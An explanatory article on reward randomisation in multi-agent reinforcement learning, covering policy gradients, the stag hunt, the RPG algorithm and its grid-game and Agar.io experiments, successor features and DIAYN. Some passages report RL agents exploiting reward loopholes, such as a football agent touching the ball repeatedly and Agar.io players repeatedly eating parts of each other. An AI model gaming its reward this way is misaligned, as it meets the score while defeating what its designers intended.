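# Reward randomisation and diverse policies in reinforcement learning

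## What is reward randomisation, and what is it meant to fix?

Reward randomisation is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. Ordinarily, a designer writes one reward function, a rule that scores what the agent does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its score. This usually produces one agent with one way of behaving. With reward randomisation, the designer chooses a distribution over reward functions, draws many functions from it and trains an agent on each. Some of these functions give high scores for speed, others for caution or for helping a teammate, so the resulting agents can behave quite differently. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021) proposed the technique under this name, for games with more than one player, in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*.

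Reward randomisation is meant to make agents less brittle. An agent that has learned only one way to behave can do very well in training and then fail when its surroundings, opponents or partners change, or when the reward turns out not to match what the designer wanted.

### Policies, returns and policy gradients

Most of the working vocabulary is standard, and Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out in full. A policy, written π, is the rule by which an agent chooses actions from what it observes. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same situation, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. Every action brings a reward r, and the return G is the sum of rewards from some moment onwards, with later rewards counting for less:

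G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Policy gradient methods pursue that aim directly. The policy is typically a neural network with adjustable parameters θ. The algorithm lets the agent play an episode, computes the return that followed each action, and shifts θ so that actions with high returns become more probable. In REINFORCE, the simplest version, the shift after one episode is

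θ ← θ + η Σₜ γᵗ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and action at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step on, and η sets the step size. Repeated many times, this amounts to walking uphill on a landscape whose height is the expected return.

### Why training tends to end in one behaviour

Training on a single reward function does not encourage an agent to vary its behaviour. If the agent sees the full state of its surroundings, and those surroundings do not adapt to it, then in each state some action has the highest expected return, and mixing in a worse action can only lower the average. Murphy states the general result that every finite problem of this type has at least one deterministic optimal policy. If two actions are equally good, any mixture of them is also optimal, but it earns no more than either action alone, so the objective does not favour keeping the mixture. *Using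 Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues, 2026) starts from this result and adds that most standard methods are designed to seek a deterministic optimal policy.

The search method further limits which policies training finds. A neural network's landscape usually has many peaks. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards* (2016) notes that gradient methods often stop at a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. The peak a run reaches depends on where the run starts and on how much of the landscape slopes towards each peak. Tang and colleagues point out that the region leading to the best outcome can be tiny compared with the whole space of policies, even in a game as small as the stag hunt, where two players choose between a risky joint hunt and a safe solitary one. Most runs then end on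 the peak that is easier to reach, and restarting from new random parameters mostly produces the same behaviour.

The traditional remedy is an entropy bonus, which goes back to Williams and Peng in 1991. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the available actions:

H = − Σₐ π(a | s) log π(a | s)

Entropy, H, is zero when the policy is certain of its action and largest when all actions are equally likely. Adding H to the objective, multiplied by some weight, keeps the policy from settling on one action too early, but it also lowers the average reward. Suppose the policy chooses once between an action worth 4 and an action worth 6, with the bonus at weight 1. The best policy under the combined objective takes the worse action about 12 per cent of the time, and its average reward falls from 6 to about 5.76. With a wider gap between the actions the rate drops quickly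 but never reaches zero, and GX-Chen and colleagues object that the optimal policy therefore keeps some probability on every action, however bad. The bonus may also fail to produce distinct strategies, because entropy is a property of individual choices. A driver with a high entropy bonus may brake at odd moments without ever becoming consistently cautious.

### The reward as weighted features

Reward randomisation leaves the learning algorithm alone and changes what it optimises. The space of all possible reward functions is far too large to sample usefully, but Tang and colleagues observe that designers nearly always build rewards from a few countable events or distances. Such a reward has the form

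r = w·φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where φ is the list of features, the things that the reward counts, and w is the list of weights, which fix how much each is worth. In a navigation task the features might be the distance to the target and whether the agent has arrived. In a strategy game they might be the types of enemy unit destroyed. With several agents, they can include each agent's own reward and the team's, so that the weights set how much an agent gains from the success of others. The usual recipe keeps φ fixed and draws w at random within some bound.

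A made-up delivery robot shows why this changes behaviour. Suppose φ₁ measures speed, φ₂ measures safety, and the robot could learn any of three policies. The table below gives each policy's feature totals over one trip. Since the reward is a weighted sum of the features, the return without discounting is the same weighted sum of their totals.

| Policy | Speed total | Safety total | Return at w = (3, 1) | Return at w = (1, 1) | Return at w = (1, 3) |
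|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 10 | 2 | 32 | 12 | 16 |
| Balanced | 7 | 7 | 28 | 14 | 28 |
| Cautious | 2 | 10 | 16 | 12 | 32 |

The robot and its streets are the same in every column, but a different policy earns the highest return in each. For positive weights, hurrying does best when speed is worth more than five thirds as much as safety, and caution does best when safety is worth more than five thirds as much as speed. Only the ratio matters, because multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every return by ten and leaves the ranking unchanged, although Tang and colleagues warn that in practice very large or very small rewards can make training unstable. A range centred on zero also includes negative weights, so some draws will reward the robot for being slow or reckless.

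Randomising the weights will not find every policy. If the balanced policy had scored only 5 on each feature, no positive weights would have selected it, because either the hurried or the cautious policy would always have earned more. Weights also cannot reward a difference that the features do not count, such as which side of the pavement the robot keeps to.

How the draws enter training also matters. If one policy trains on all the rewards with no information about which one applies, its average return equals its return under the average weights. Averaging (3, 1) and (1, 3) gives (2, 2), so the robot learns only the balanced policy. GX-Chen and colleagues describe this collapse into average, unspecialised behaviour as the common outcome of standard policy gradients on a distribution of rewards. To keep the variety, a designer can train a separate policy for each draw, give the policy the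 weights as an input, or change the objective.

### Neighbouring techniques

Reward randomisation is easy to confuse with several other methods that add randomness or extra reward. In *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation*, Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) add a new random number, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, to every reward the agent receives. This noise pushes learning in varied directions early on, then shrinks, to zero if the designer chooses, so that the original reward governs the end of training. Reward randomisation instead draws a whole reward function and keeps it fixed while the agent learns the behaviour it favours. The robot with w = (1, 3) therefore has a different goal from the other robots, whereas adding noise to a robot's rewards makes the signal less steady without changing the goal.

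A designer can also randomise the physics of a simulator, varying friction or the weight of a load from one episode to the next, so that the robot has to make the same delivery under many conditions. Reward randomisation varies the goal instead of the physics, and a designer can use both methods together.

Novelty bonuses reward an agent for reaching states it has seldom visited. Some are based on visit counts, and others on errors in the agent's predictions. They help when ordinary rewards are rare, but Ma and colleagues note that a new state need not be a useful one. These bonuses depend on the agent's history, and count-based ones shrink as the agent explores, whereas randomly drawn weights do not depend on that history.

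### Opponents and equilibria

The argument for a single deterministic policy assumed that the environment does not adapt, but other players often do. A best response is the policy that earns the most with a given set of opponents or partners. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of policies in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing alone. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose each move with probability one third, because an opponent who notices a pattern can exploit it.

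Exploitability puts a number on this. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, let J(π₁, π₂) be the first player's expected reward. Then

exploitability(π₁, π₂) = ½ [ max over π₁′ of J(π₁′, π₂) − min over π₂′ of J(π₁, π₂′) ]

The first term is the payoff a best response earns against player two, and the second is the lowest payoff to which a best response can hold player one. At an equilibrium the two terms are equal, so the exploitability is zero. If both players always choose rock, and a win is worth 1, the terms are 1 and −1 and the exploitability is 1. Finding a true best response is hard in large games, so researchers often train an attacker by reinforcement learning instead. If the attacker is weaker than the best response, the policy will seem less exploitable than it is.

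Self-play, the usual way to train for such games, pits an agent against copies of itself. Murphy reports that it provably reaches an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both players see everything. But in games with hidden information, such as poker, or partly shared interests, Murphy reports that self-play can cycle through strategies and produce a policy that opponents easily exploit.

### Four kinds of brittleness

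The simplest failure occurs when the environment changes. A robot that has learned only one route fails when a wall blocks that route, even if a slightly longer one was open all along, because it had no reason to learn the longer route during training.

In competition, a policy is at risk from an opponent who looks for its weaknesses. Self-play tests the policy only against the moves its own copies make, so a weakness that none of them exploits can survive to the end of training.

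An unfamiliar partner causes a different problem, because a good policy may still not fit the partner's. Murphy gives the textbook example of a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers opera and the other football. Both going to the opera is an equilibrium, and so is both going to the football. Copies of an agent that train together will settle on one convention, and they will fail to coordinate with a partner that learned the other. Zero-shot coordination means working with a partner the agent never met in training, with no chance to learn.

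Finally, the reward may be wrong. Reward misspecification is a gap between the reward used in training and what the designer wanted, and reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly by exploiting that gap. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Better optimisation makes this problem worse. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that a designer who is unsure of the reward should express that uncertainty in the objective, since committing to one behaviour can be a mistake when several rewards are plausible.

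### What a population can do

A population is a set of policies trained for use together, and it can help in three ways.

The population of policies can be used to train another agent. Tang and colleagues draw a different opponent from the population for each episode and do not tell the learning agent which one it faces. The agent has to work this out from the opponent's moves, so it needs a memory and a game that lasts more than one move. The same method works with partners instead of opponents. How well it prepares the agent for unfamiliar players depends on whether the population contains policies that behave like them.

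A population can also provide a set of policies to choose from later. If the hurried policy keeps tipping the robot over on ice, the operator can switch to the cautious one without any new training. This works only if the population contains a suitable policy and there is some way to identify it, such as a few trial runs or a person's judgement.

The remaining use of diverse policies is to mix them so that an opponent can't easily predict the next move. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock", "always paper" and "always scissors" are each easy to beat, but choosing among them at random with equal probability is an equilibrium strategy. The proportions matter as much as the variety. A player who picks rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each still uses all three moves, but loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper.

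None of these uses requires the population to come from random rewards. Designers also build populations from different random starting points, from saved earlier versions of one agent, or by giving each agent a bonus for being unlike the others. So evidence that a varied population helps doesn't by itself show that reward randomisation is the best way to get one.

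## How does a changed reward uncover strategies that ordinary training misses?

Tang and colleagues begin with the stag hunt, a game simple enough to calculate by hand how often ordinary training ends in the worse of two equilibria. Two hunters simultaneously choose Stag or Hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, so a hunter who goes after it alone catches nothing. The table gives one hunter's payoffs from their example.

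| | Partner plays Stag | Partner plays Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunter plays Stag | a = 4 | c = −10 |
| Hunter plays Hare | b = 3 | d = 1 |

Both hunters playing Stag is an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to Hare would get 3 instead of 4. Both playing Hare is also an equilibrium, since a hunter who switched to Stag would get −10 instead of 1. Each hunter gets four times as much in the Stag equilibrium.

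### Why training settles on Hare

Suppose each hunter's whole policy is one number, the probability of playing Stag, and call the partner's number θ₂. The policy gradient for the first hunter is then the difference between what Stag and Hare earn against that partner:

(a − b)θ₂ − (d − c)(1 − θ₂) = θ₂ − 11(1 − θ₂) = 12θ₂ − 11

If the partner plays Stag, the first hunter earns 1 more by choosing Stag than by choosing Hare. If the partner plays Hare, the first hunter earns 11 less by choosing Stag. The first hunter therefore moves towards Stag only when the partner's probability of playing Stag, θ₂, is above 11/12, or about 92 per cent. Tang and colleagues write the ratio of the gain to the loss as ε = (a − b)/(d − c), which is 1/11 here, and the threshold for any stag hunt is 1/(1 + ε).

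Training normally starts each hunter with a random probability of playing Stag. If both probabilities are below 11/12, each hunter becomes less likely to play Stag, which makes Stag an even worse choice for the other, until both play Hare. They can learn to play Stag only if at least one of them starts above 11/12, which happens with probability 1 − (11/12)² = 23/144, or about 16 per cent. The first theorem in the paper generalises this: policy gradient finds the better equilibrium with probability at most (2ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε + ε²).

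The real chance is much lower, because one hunter who is likely to choose Stag is rarely enough. Suppose one hunter starts with a 0.95 probability of choosing Stag and the other with 0.5. The second hunter's gradient is 12 × 0.95 − 11 = 0.4, so its probability of choosing Stag rises slowly. The first hunter's gradient is 12 × 0.5 − 11 = −5, so its probability falls quickly, and it abandons Stag long before the second hunter adopts it. If both follow their gradients exactly and at the same speed, they reach Stag only when their starting probabilities average more than 11/12, which happens in 1 start out of 72, or 1.4 per cent.

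A harsher penalty makes training less likely to reach Stag. With c = −5, the theorem's upper bound on the probability is 27 per cent and the exact value is about 4 per cent; with c = −100, they are 2 per cent and 0.02 per cent. Tang and colleagues also ran proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, on four versions of the game with c between −5 and −100. Over ten random seeds, PPO rarely reached Stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

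Hunters who start with middling probabilities try all four outcomes in the first few rounds, and the calculation above gives them exact gradients, so the problem is not a lack of exploration. They learn, correctly, that Stag is a bad choice against their current partner. A bonus for trying new things doesn't change that, so it is not surprising that exploration methods do poorly in the larger games below.

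### What random payoffs change

Tang and colleagues propose changing the payoffs rather than the hunters. They draw a, b, c and d independently and uniformly between −1 and 1, train a new pair of hunters on the resulting game, and repeat this N times. They then score every trained pair in the original stag hunt and keep the best. In the weighted reward, the features are the four possible outcomes and the weights are their payoffs.

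A randomly drawn game may not be a stag hunt. Its outcome depends mostly on which action is better against each of the partner's choices, which gives four equally likely cases.

| Drawn payoffs | Where training ends | Chance of the case | Chance that both then play Stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b and c > d | Both play Stag | 1/4 | 1 |
| a < b and c < d | Both play Hare | 1/4 | 0 |
| a > b and c < d | Both play Stag or both play Hare, depending on the start | 1/4 | 1/2 |
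| a < b and c > d | One plays Stag and the other Hare | 1/4 | 0 |

The one half in the third row comes from symmetry, since swapping the names "Stag" and "Hare" turns any game of that type into an equally likely one with the outcomes reversed. Adding up the rows gives a probability of 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8 that a single draw produces a pair of stag hunters. After N draws, the chance that at least one pair plays Stag is 1 − (5/8)ᴺ.

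The second theorem in the paper gives a lower bound of 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is slightly higher than the correct figure of 1 − 0.625ᴺ. It would need a success rate of 40 per cent per draw, but the true rate is 37.5 per cent. The error is in the proof in Tang and colleagues' appendix. They correctly put an upper bound of 0.6 on the chance that at least one hunter starts with a gradient pointing towards Hare (the actual value is about 0.591), but they then treat every other start as a success. In the games of the last row, both hunters can begin by moving towards Stag and still end up making different choices, because each does better by choosing the opposite of what the partner chooses.

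The correction makes little difference, because ten draws are enough for a 99 per cent chance of success under either formula. Restarting ordinary training from new random points would take about 330 runs to reach the same chance at the exact success rate of 1 in 72, and 27 even at the theorem's upper bound on that rate. More importantly, the number of draws does not depend on ε. Making the original stag hunt more dangerous makes restarts less likely to work, but it does not affect the random draws, which do not use the original payoffs until the scoring at the end.

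Paying each player the sum of both players' rewards, as Peysakhovich and Lerer had earlier proposed, is a simpler change that also helps here. Tang and colleagues treat it as a special case of their method. With the example payoffs, both hunters would get 8 if they hunt the stag together, −7 if only one hunts it, and 2 if both hunt hares. The threshold drops from 11/12 to 3/8, and about 72 per cent of random starts then lead to Stag. If a designer already knows that selfishness is the obstacle, one well-chosen reward may do as well as many random ones. The argument for random draws is that the designer often won't know this, and reward sharing was not enough in the larger games.

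### The algorithm

The full method, Reward-Randomized Policy Gradient (RPG), applies the same idea to games with many states and moves. Tang and colleagues describe it for two players, though it extends to more.

1. The designer fixes the features, sets a bound on the size of the weights, and draws N sets of weights within it.
2. For each set, a fresh pair of policies trains by policy gradient in a copy of the game that is identical except for the reward. The N runs are independent, so they can go on in parallel.
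3. Each trained pair plays the original game, and an evaluation function E scores the result.
4. The pair with the highest score is selected.
5. The critic warms up. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and uses its predictions to make the gradient estimates less noisy. The selected pair's critic learned to predict the altered reward, so it now trains on the original reward while the policy stays frozen.
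6. The selected pair trains further on the original reward, a phase known as fine-tuning.

Without the warm-up phase, the first updates would use the wrong critic and could damage the policy that the search has just found. Tang and colleagues report that the warm-up stabilises training considerably.

Fine-tuning is needed because a pair of policies in equilibrium under the altered reward may not be in equilibrium under the original one. In the stag hunt, cooperation lasts when the original reward is restored. Two hunters who learned in a friendlier game to play Stag nearly always both have a probability of playing it above 11/12, so the original gradient pushes them further towards Stag. If hunting a hare beside a stag hunter paid 5 instead of 3, however, Hare would always be the better choice. Mutual Stag would no longer be an equilibrium, and fine-tuning would undo the cooperation however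 well the hunters had learned it. RPG can therefore find equilibria that ordinary training misses, but only ones that exist in the original game.

The method also assumes that the designer can say which equilibrium is best. For E, Tang and colleagues use a weighted average of the two players' returns. They note that the weights don't matter in their games, because every equilibrium they found gives both players equal returns. The couple choosing between opera and football disagree about which equilibrium is best. RPG could still discover both equilibria, but someone would have to decide whose preference counts for more before it could select one.

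### Monster-Hunt and Escalation

Tang and colleagues tested RPG on three games that they call temporal trust dilemmas. Each game has a safe equilibrium that is easy to learn and a risky one with higher rewards that requires both players to cooperate over many moves. They repeated each experiment with three random seeds, which is enough to show a large effect but gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary.

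Monster-Hunt is played on a five-by-five grid with two agents, two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearer agent. According to the rules that Tang, Yu and colleagues published with their code, an agent gains 2 for eating an apple and loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. If both agents meet the monster at the same moment, each gains 5. An apple that is eaten or a monster that is met then reappears at a random place. The reward thus has three features (a joint catch, an apple and a lone meeting), with original weights (5, 2, −2).

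A single move, taken on its own, resembles the stag hunt. If the partner joins the hunt with probability p, going for the monster earns 5p − 2(1 − p) on average, which beats an apple only when p is above 4/7. Two agents that still move more or less at random seldom arrive on the same square together, so early in training, going for the monster mostly brings penalties. Both agents learn to avoid it and eat apples. By the same rough arithmetic, full reward sharing lowers the threshold to 2/7, but meeting the monster alone still brings a penalty of 2.

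Tang and colleagues found that RPG consistently reached a much higher payoff than six alternatives: plain policy gradient, policy gradient with shared rewards, a population of as many policies as RPG trained, run in parallel on the original reward, a bonus for rarely visited states, MAVEN (an exploration method for teams of agents), and DIAYN (a skill-discovery method that rewards policies for being distinguishable from one another). The parallel population matters most as a control because it had as many attempts as RPG, so RPG's advantage can't come simply from training more policies and keeping the best.

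One useful draw of the reward weights was (5, 0, 2). It makes apples worthless and gives a reward of 2 for meeting the monster alone, so an agent benefits from approaching the monster whatever its partner does. Two agents that both approach it will sometimes meet it together, and they learn to coordinate from the bonus of 5. Usually they cooperated passively, settling on one square and waiting for the monster. Occasionally, with the same weights, they learned the best strategy, which is to find each other first and then chase the monster side by side. Chasing earns more reward because the next catch comes sooner. No single set of weights reliably produced this strategy before fine-tuning, but the complete procedure found it every time.

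In Escalation, one square of the grid is lit, and when both agents step on it, each gains 1 and a neighbouring square lights up. If only one agent steps on the lit square, it loses 0.9L, where L is the number of steps they have cooperated so far. An agent that considers only its next reward expects to gain from following the light only if its partner follows with probability above 0.9L/(1 + 0.9L). This threshold is 47 per cent after one cooperative step, 82 per cent after five and 90 per cent after ten. For every L, there is an equilibrium in which both agents follow the light for L steps and then leave it together.

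The reward here depends on two features, which are whether both agents stand on the light and, if only one does, how long they had cooperated until then. The original weights are (1, −0.9). Different randomly drawn weights led to different lengths of cooperation. With weights of (1, 0), which remove the penalty, the agents learned to follow the light indefinitely. This is also the highest-reward equilibrium of the original game, so fine-tuning could not improve on it.

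*Continuously Discovering Novel Strategies via Reward-Switching Policy Optimization* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2022), which shares an author with the first study, retested RPG on both games as a baseline for a new method. The new method pushes each new policy away from those already found and needs no random rewards. In Escalation, RPG was the only baseline to find any cooperative equilibrium. Plain policy gradient, a novelty bonus and an earlier diversity method found none. In Monster-Hunt, the other three baselines learned only to eat apples in 20 attempts. RPG did better but missed one strategy, in which the agents wait for the monster at an edge of the grid instead of in a corner. The new method found that strategy, along with apple-eating, waiting in a corner and the chase.

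Zhou and colleagues object that RPG works only where the structure of the reward is known, and that in most problems nobody has a list of informative features to reweight. The two grid games support this objection. In both, the penalty for misplaced trust is a separate feature, so a random draw that sets it near zero or makes it positive removes the dilemma. If the designer had written the reward as a single score, random weights could only have scaled that score or changed its sign, and neither would have taught the agents to hunt together. In the original comparison, policy gradient with shared rewards used some knowledge of the reward's structure, while the other baselines had only the score.

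### Agar.io

The third game is based on Agar.io, a popular online game in which each player steers one or more cells around a dish, eating smaller cells to gain mass and avoiding larger ones. Large cells move more slowly, and a player can split a large enough cell in two. Tang and colleagues built a version with two learning players and tiny cells that flee when a player comes near. The tiny cells are faster than the players, so one player struggles to catch them, but two can surround them. To do so, the players must stay close together, where the larger one can eat the smaller for a big immediate gain.

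Two weights vary. The first scales the reward for eating the other player, and the second sets how much each player shares in the other's reward. The original game has weights of (1, 0).

In the standard setting, a player's reward equals its change in mass. Under these original weights, the players mostly hunted alone and averaged 0.48 cooperative catches per episode. A catch counted as cooperative when a player caught a tiny cell with the other player close by. Under weights of (1, 1), which share rewards fully, the average rose to 2.20. Full sharing works here because the eater's gain and the victim's loss cancel out, so neither player profits when one eats the other. Even so, players caught each other's cells more often with sharing (0.53 times per episode) than without it (0.29), perhaps because they spent more time together. The count of cooperative catches is based only on closeness,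 so it doesn't distinguish deliberate joint hunts from cases where both players happen to be near the same prey.

In the aggressive setting, a player still gains x for adding mass but loses nothing when it is eaten, so no loss cancels the eater's gain and reward sharing backfires. Under weights of (1, 1), the smaller player learned to run into the larger one and be eaten, since this earned both of them more than its slow hunting would have. Cooperative catches fell to 0.03 per episode. Removing the reward for eating the other player restored cooperation, with 2.33 cooperative catches per episode under weights of (0, 1) and 1.60 under (0, 0), where the players shared nothing. It would be hard to guess from the standard setting that sharing was the wrong thing to change, and this is the paper's best argument for searching over weights instead of trusting one idea about cooperation.

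Tang and colleagues report that RPG, after fine-tuning, averaged 8.9 on the original reward in this setting. The parallel population scored 3.3, and random network distillation, a novelty bonus based on prediction errors, scored 3.2. Although the experiment used only three seeds, a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is less clear that the score measures good teamwork. In some runs with weights of (0.5, 1), the players found a loophole. They split into small cells and ate parts of each other without eating each other completely. Being eaten carries no penalty in the aggressive setting, so every bite was a net gain. The smaller player then left to hunt, grew, came back and split again. Tang and colleagues call this strategy "perpetual", after the perpetual-motion machine, and it earned the highest reward of the five joint strategies they compared. Other runs with the same weights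 ended in ordinary cooperation or in sacrifice. So a search for high-scoring equilibria will also find ones that score highly for reasons the designer did not intend, and an evaluation function based only on the score will select them.

The weights that produced these strategies are nearly all zeros, ones and halves. With two weights, a designer could try much the same rewards using a small grid of hand-picked values. The Agar.io results are strong evidence that changing the reward helps, but weaker evidence that the changes have to be random. Random draws should matter more when there are too many features for a grid search, but these three games have only two or three features each.

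### Agents that adapt to their opponent

RPG selects one of its N policy pairs as the winner and discards the rest. Tang and colleagues use the discarded pairs to train a new agent, which plays the original game against a randomly drawn opponent in each episode without being told which one it is. They need only one policy for each distinct equilibrium, since many of the policies behave alike.

The new agent's policy isn't told which opponent it faces, but its critic is, and the critic has a separate output for each training opponent. The agent doesn't need this label after training, because the critic is used only in training. This setup makes learning steadier because a joint hunt has a good return with a cooperative partner and a poor one with a partner that acts alone. A critic that couldn't distinguish the two would have to predict something in between.

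For Monster-Hunt, Tang and colleagues took policies from eight sets of reward weights, trained an adaptive agent against half of them and held back the rest for testing. Both halves included the same four types of player: one that always heads for the monster, one that does so while keeping away from its partner, one that tries to hunt jointly, and one that only eats apples. The agent did well against all the held-out opponents. It even made joint catches with the type that keeps away from its partner, because that type always goes to the monster and the agent can meet it there.

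The test in Agar.io was harder. In the standard setting, Tang and colleagues chose cooperative and competitive policies, again using half for training and half for testing, and replaced the opponent halfway through each test episode. An agent that had been hunting alongside a cooperative player then faced one that would eat it, or the other way round. They compared its play in the second half with that of a purely cooperative specialist and a purely competitive one. On average, the adaptive agent performed nearly as well as whichever specialist suited the new opponent. It hunted with cooperative opponents and avoided being exploited by competitive ones.

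The agent changed its behaviour after the switch, even though it had trained with a single opponent per episode and could have learned to choose a response early and stick to it. How well it adapted is less clear, because the standard deviations of the rewards, measured over three seeds, are large compared with the differences between the three agents. The averages differ in the expected direction, but they are too uncertain to show how much lower the adaptive agent's reward is than a specialist's.

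The choice of test opponents limits the result further. The held-out policies were new to the agent, but they came from the same random rewards over the same features, and Tang and colleagues made sure that they covered the same types of behaviour as the training set. The agent therefore only had to recognise new examples of familiar kinds of player. Meeting an unfamiliar kind of player is a different problem, which other researchers have studied with partners whose preferences are hidden. In the retest by Zhou and colleagues, for example, RPG never found the Monster-Hunt strategy of waiting at an edge, so an adaptive agent trained only on RPG's policies would never have met a partner who plays that way, even though the strategy is an equilibrium of the game.

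## How are many rewards turned into many different policies?

RPG is one of several methods for producing varied policies. These methods differ mainly in their source of variety, which can be the designer's list of features, a classifier that learns to tell policies apart, a rule against repeating earlier solutions, or a map of behaviours that the user defines in advance.

### A separate run for each reward

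RPG takes the most direct approach, a separate policy for each of N sets of weights:

πᵢ = the policy π that maximises J(π; wᵢ)

where J(π; w) is the expected return of π under weights w. The runs share nothing, so twenty rewards cost twenty times as much as one. The objective also does nothing to protect performance on the original task, which plays no part until the designer scores the finished policies.

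*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a milder version, which adds the random reward to the original one instead of replacing it. The agents make soup together in a simulated kitchen. For each run, every agent gets a random coefficient for each kind of event, such as picking up a plate, and receives that amount whenever it triggers the event. It also gets the usual rewards for making soup, so it still has a reason to make soup whatever the coefficients are. The coefficients are larger for rarer events. Their magnitude is 0.5 for picking up a plate and 0.15 for putting an onion in the pot, because each soup needs one plate but three onions. If the magnitudes were equal, the onion coefficient would affect the total reward about three times as much as the plate coefficient, and the draws would differ mainly in how much they reward putting onions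 in the pot.

### One policy that takes the weights as input

A reward-conditioned policy replaces the N runs with one. The network receives the weights along with its observations, and training maximises its average return over the whole distribution D of weights:

maximise over θ: E over w ~ D of J(π_θ(a | s, w); w)

Each episode begins with a new draw of w. The agent takes w as an input, receives the reward w·φ at every step, and updates its parameters. It can therefore behave differently under each set of weights, while using what it learns about the streets under one set in all the others. This saves a lot of training, but a single network has to represent every behaviour. *In Search for Architectures and Loss Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that several designs of this kind, including a version of PPO, produced a continuous range of policies in a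 simple test environment.

The theory of reusing policies across weights comes from Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. The successor features of a policy are the discounted feature totals that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …]

The expected return under any weights w is then w·ψ(s, a). The speed and safety totals in the earlier table for the delivery robot are undiscounted successor features at the start of a trip. An agent can learn ψ with the same algorithms that predict rewards, because each feature takes the place of a reward. It can then evaluate an old policy under new weights with one multiplication per feature and no further experience.

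Generalised policy improvement uses these predictions to combine old policies. In each state, it considers every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the first action of the best combination:

π(s) = the action a that maximises, over all stored policies i, w·ψᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a clear road and then a crowded one. Driving fast earns 5 points of speed on the clear road and 1 on the crowded road. Driving carefully earns 1 point of safety on the clear road and 5 on the crowded road. A hurried policy, trained on speed alone, drives fast on both and totals (6, 0), while a cautious policy totals (0, 6). Under new weights of (1, 1), each is worth 6. At the start of the trip, however, driving fast once and then following the cautious policy has successor features of (5, 5), worth 10. The robot therefore drives fast on the clear road and carefully on the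 crowded one without new training, although neither stored policy does this.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the combined policy does at least as well as the best stored policy, except for a possible loss due to prediction errors. If every predicted return is within ε of the true value, this loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, errors of 0.1 allow a loss of up to 20, so the guarantee can be too weak to be useful.

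Even with perfect predictions, the combined policy may not be the best possible one. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2022) treats each feature as a separate objective, which makes reuse across weights equivalent to multi-objective reinforcement learning with a weighted sum. It shows that generalised policy improvement is optimal for any reward built from those features if the stored policies form a convex coverage set, meaning that they include an optimal policy for every possible set of weights.

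Successor features are now part of zero-shot reinforcement learning, in which an agent must act well on a new reward without further training. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats them and generalised policy improvement as two of its foundations. Many recent methods learn the features instead of relying on a designer's list, according to the review of the field in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026). The review also covers methods that train on many randomly generated rewards and learn to compress each reward function into a short code, which the policy takes as input. Reward randomisation is therefore used to prepare one general agent as well as to find separate strategies.

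### Rewards from a classifier

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, did without a task reward altogether. Their method, DIAYN, gives the policy a label z as an extra input and calls its behaviour under each label a skill. The aim is for an observer to be able to work out the label from the states that the agent visits. Mutual information measures how much the states S reveal about the label Z:

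I(S; Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log p(z | s)] − E[log p(z)]

H(Z) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing a state, and H(Z | S) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The agent cannot compute p(z | s), the true probability of a label given a state, so DIAYN trains a classifier q(z | s), the discriminator, to estimate it. Using q in place of p can only lower the average, because the difference between the two averages is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch between probability distributions that is never negative. Raising the version with q therefore raises a lower bound on the mutual information. The expression inside that average becomes the reward for each step:

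r = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Training repeats four steps.

1. Draw a label z, with every label equally likely.
2. Play a whole episode with the policy for that label.
3. At each state, pay the agent r.
4. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, and the discriminator to guess labels more accurately.

With ten skills, p(z) is 0.1. The agent gets zero reward in a state where the discriminator gives the right label a probability of 0.1, which is chance. It gets log 10, or about 2.3, where that probability is 1, and about −0.7 where it is 0.05. DIAYN also adds an entropy bonus, so that each skill acts as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable. This pushes the skills apart, since a skill that moves at random near another would be hard to identify.

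Eysenbach and colleagues keep the labels equally likely throughout training. An earlier method, variational intrinsic control, also learned the labels' probabilities. It soon sampled only a handful of skills, because the more distinctive ones came up more often and got most of the training. On a simulated two-legged runner, DIAYN's skills included running forwards and backwards at various speeds, doing flips and falling over. Some of these would score well on an ordinary running task and others badly, as expected when training never uses the task reward.

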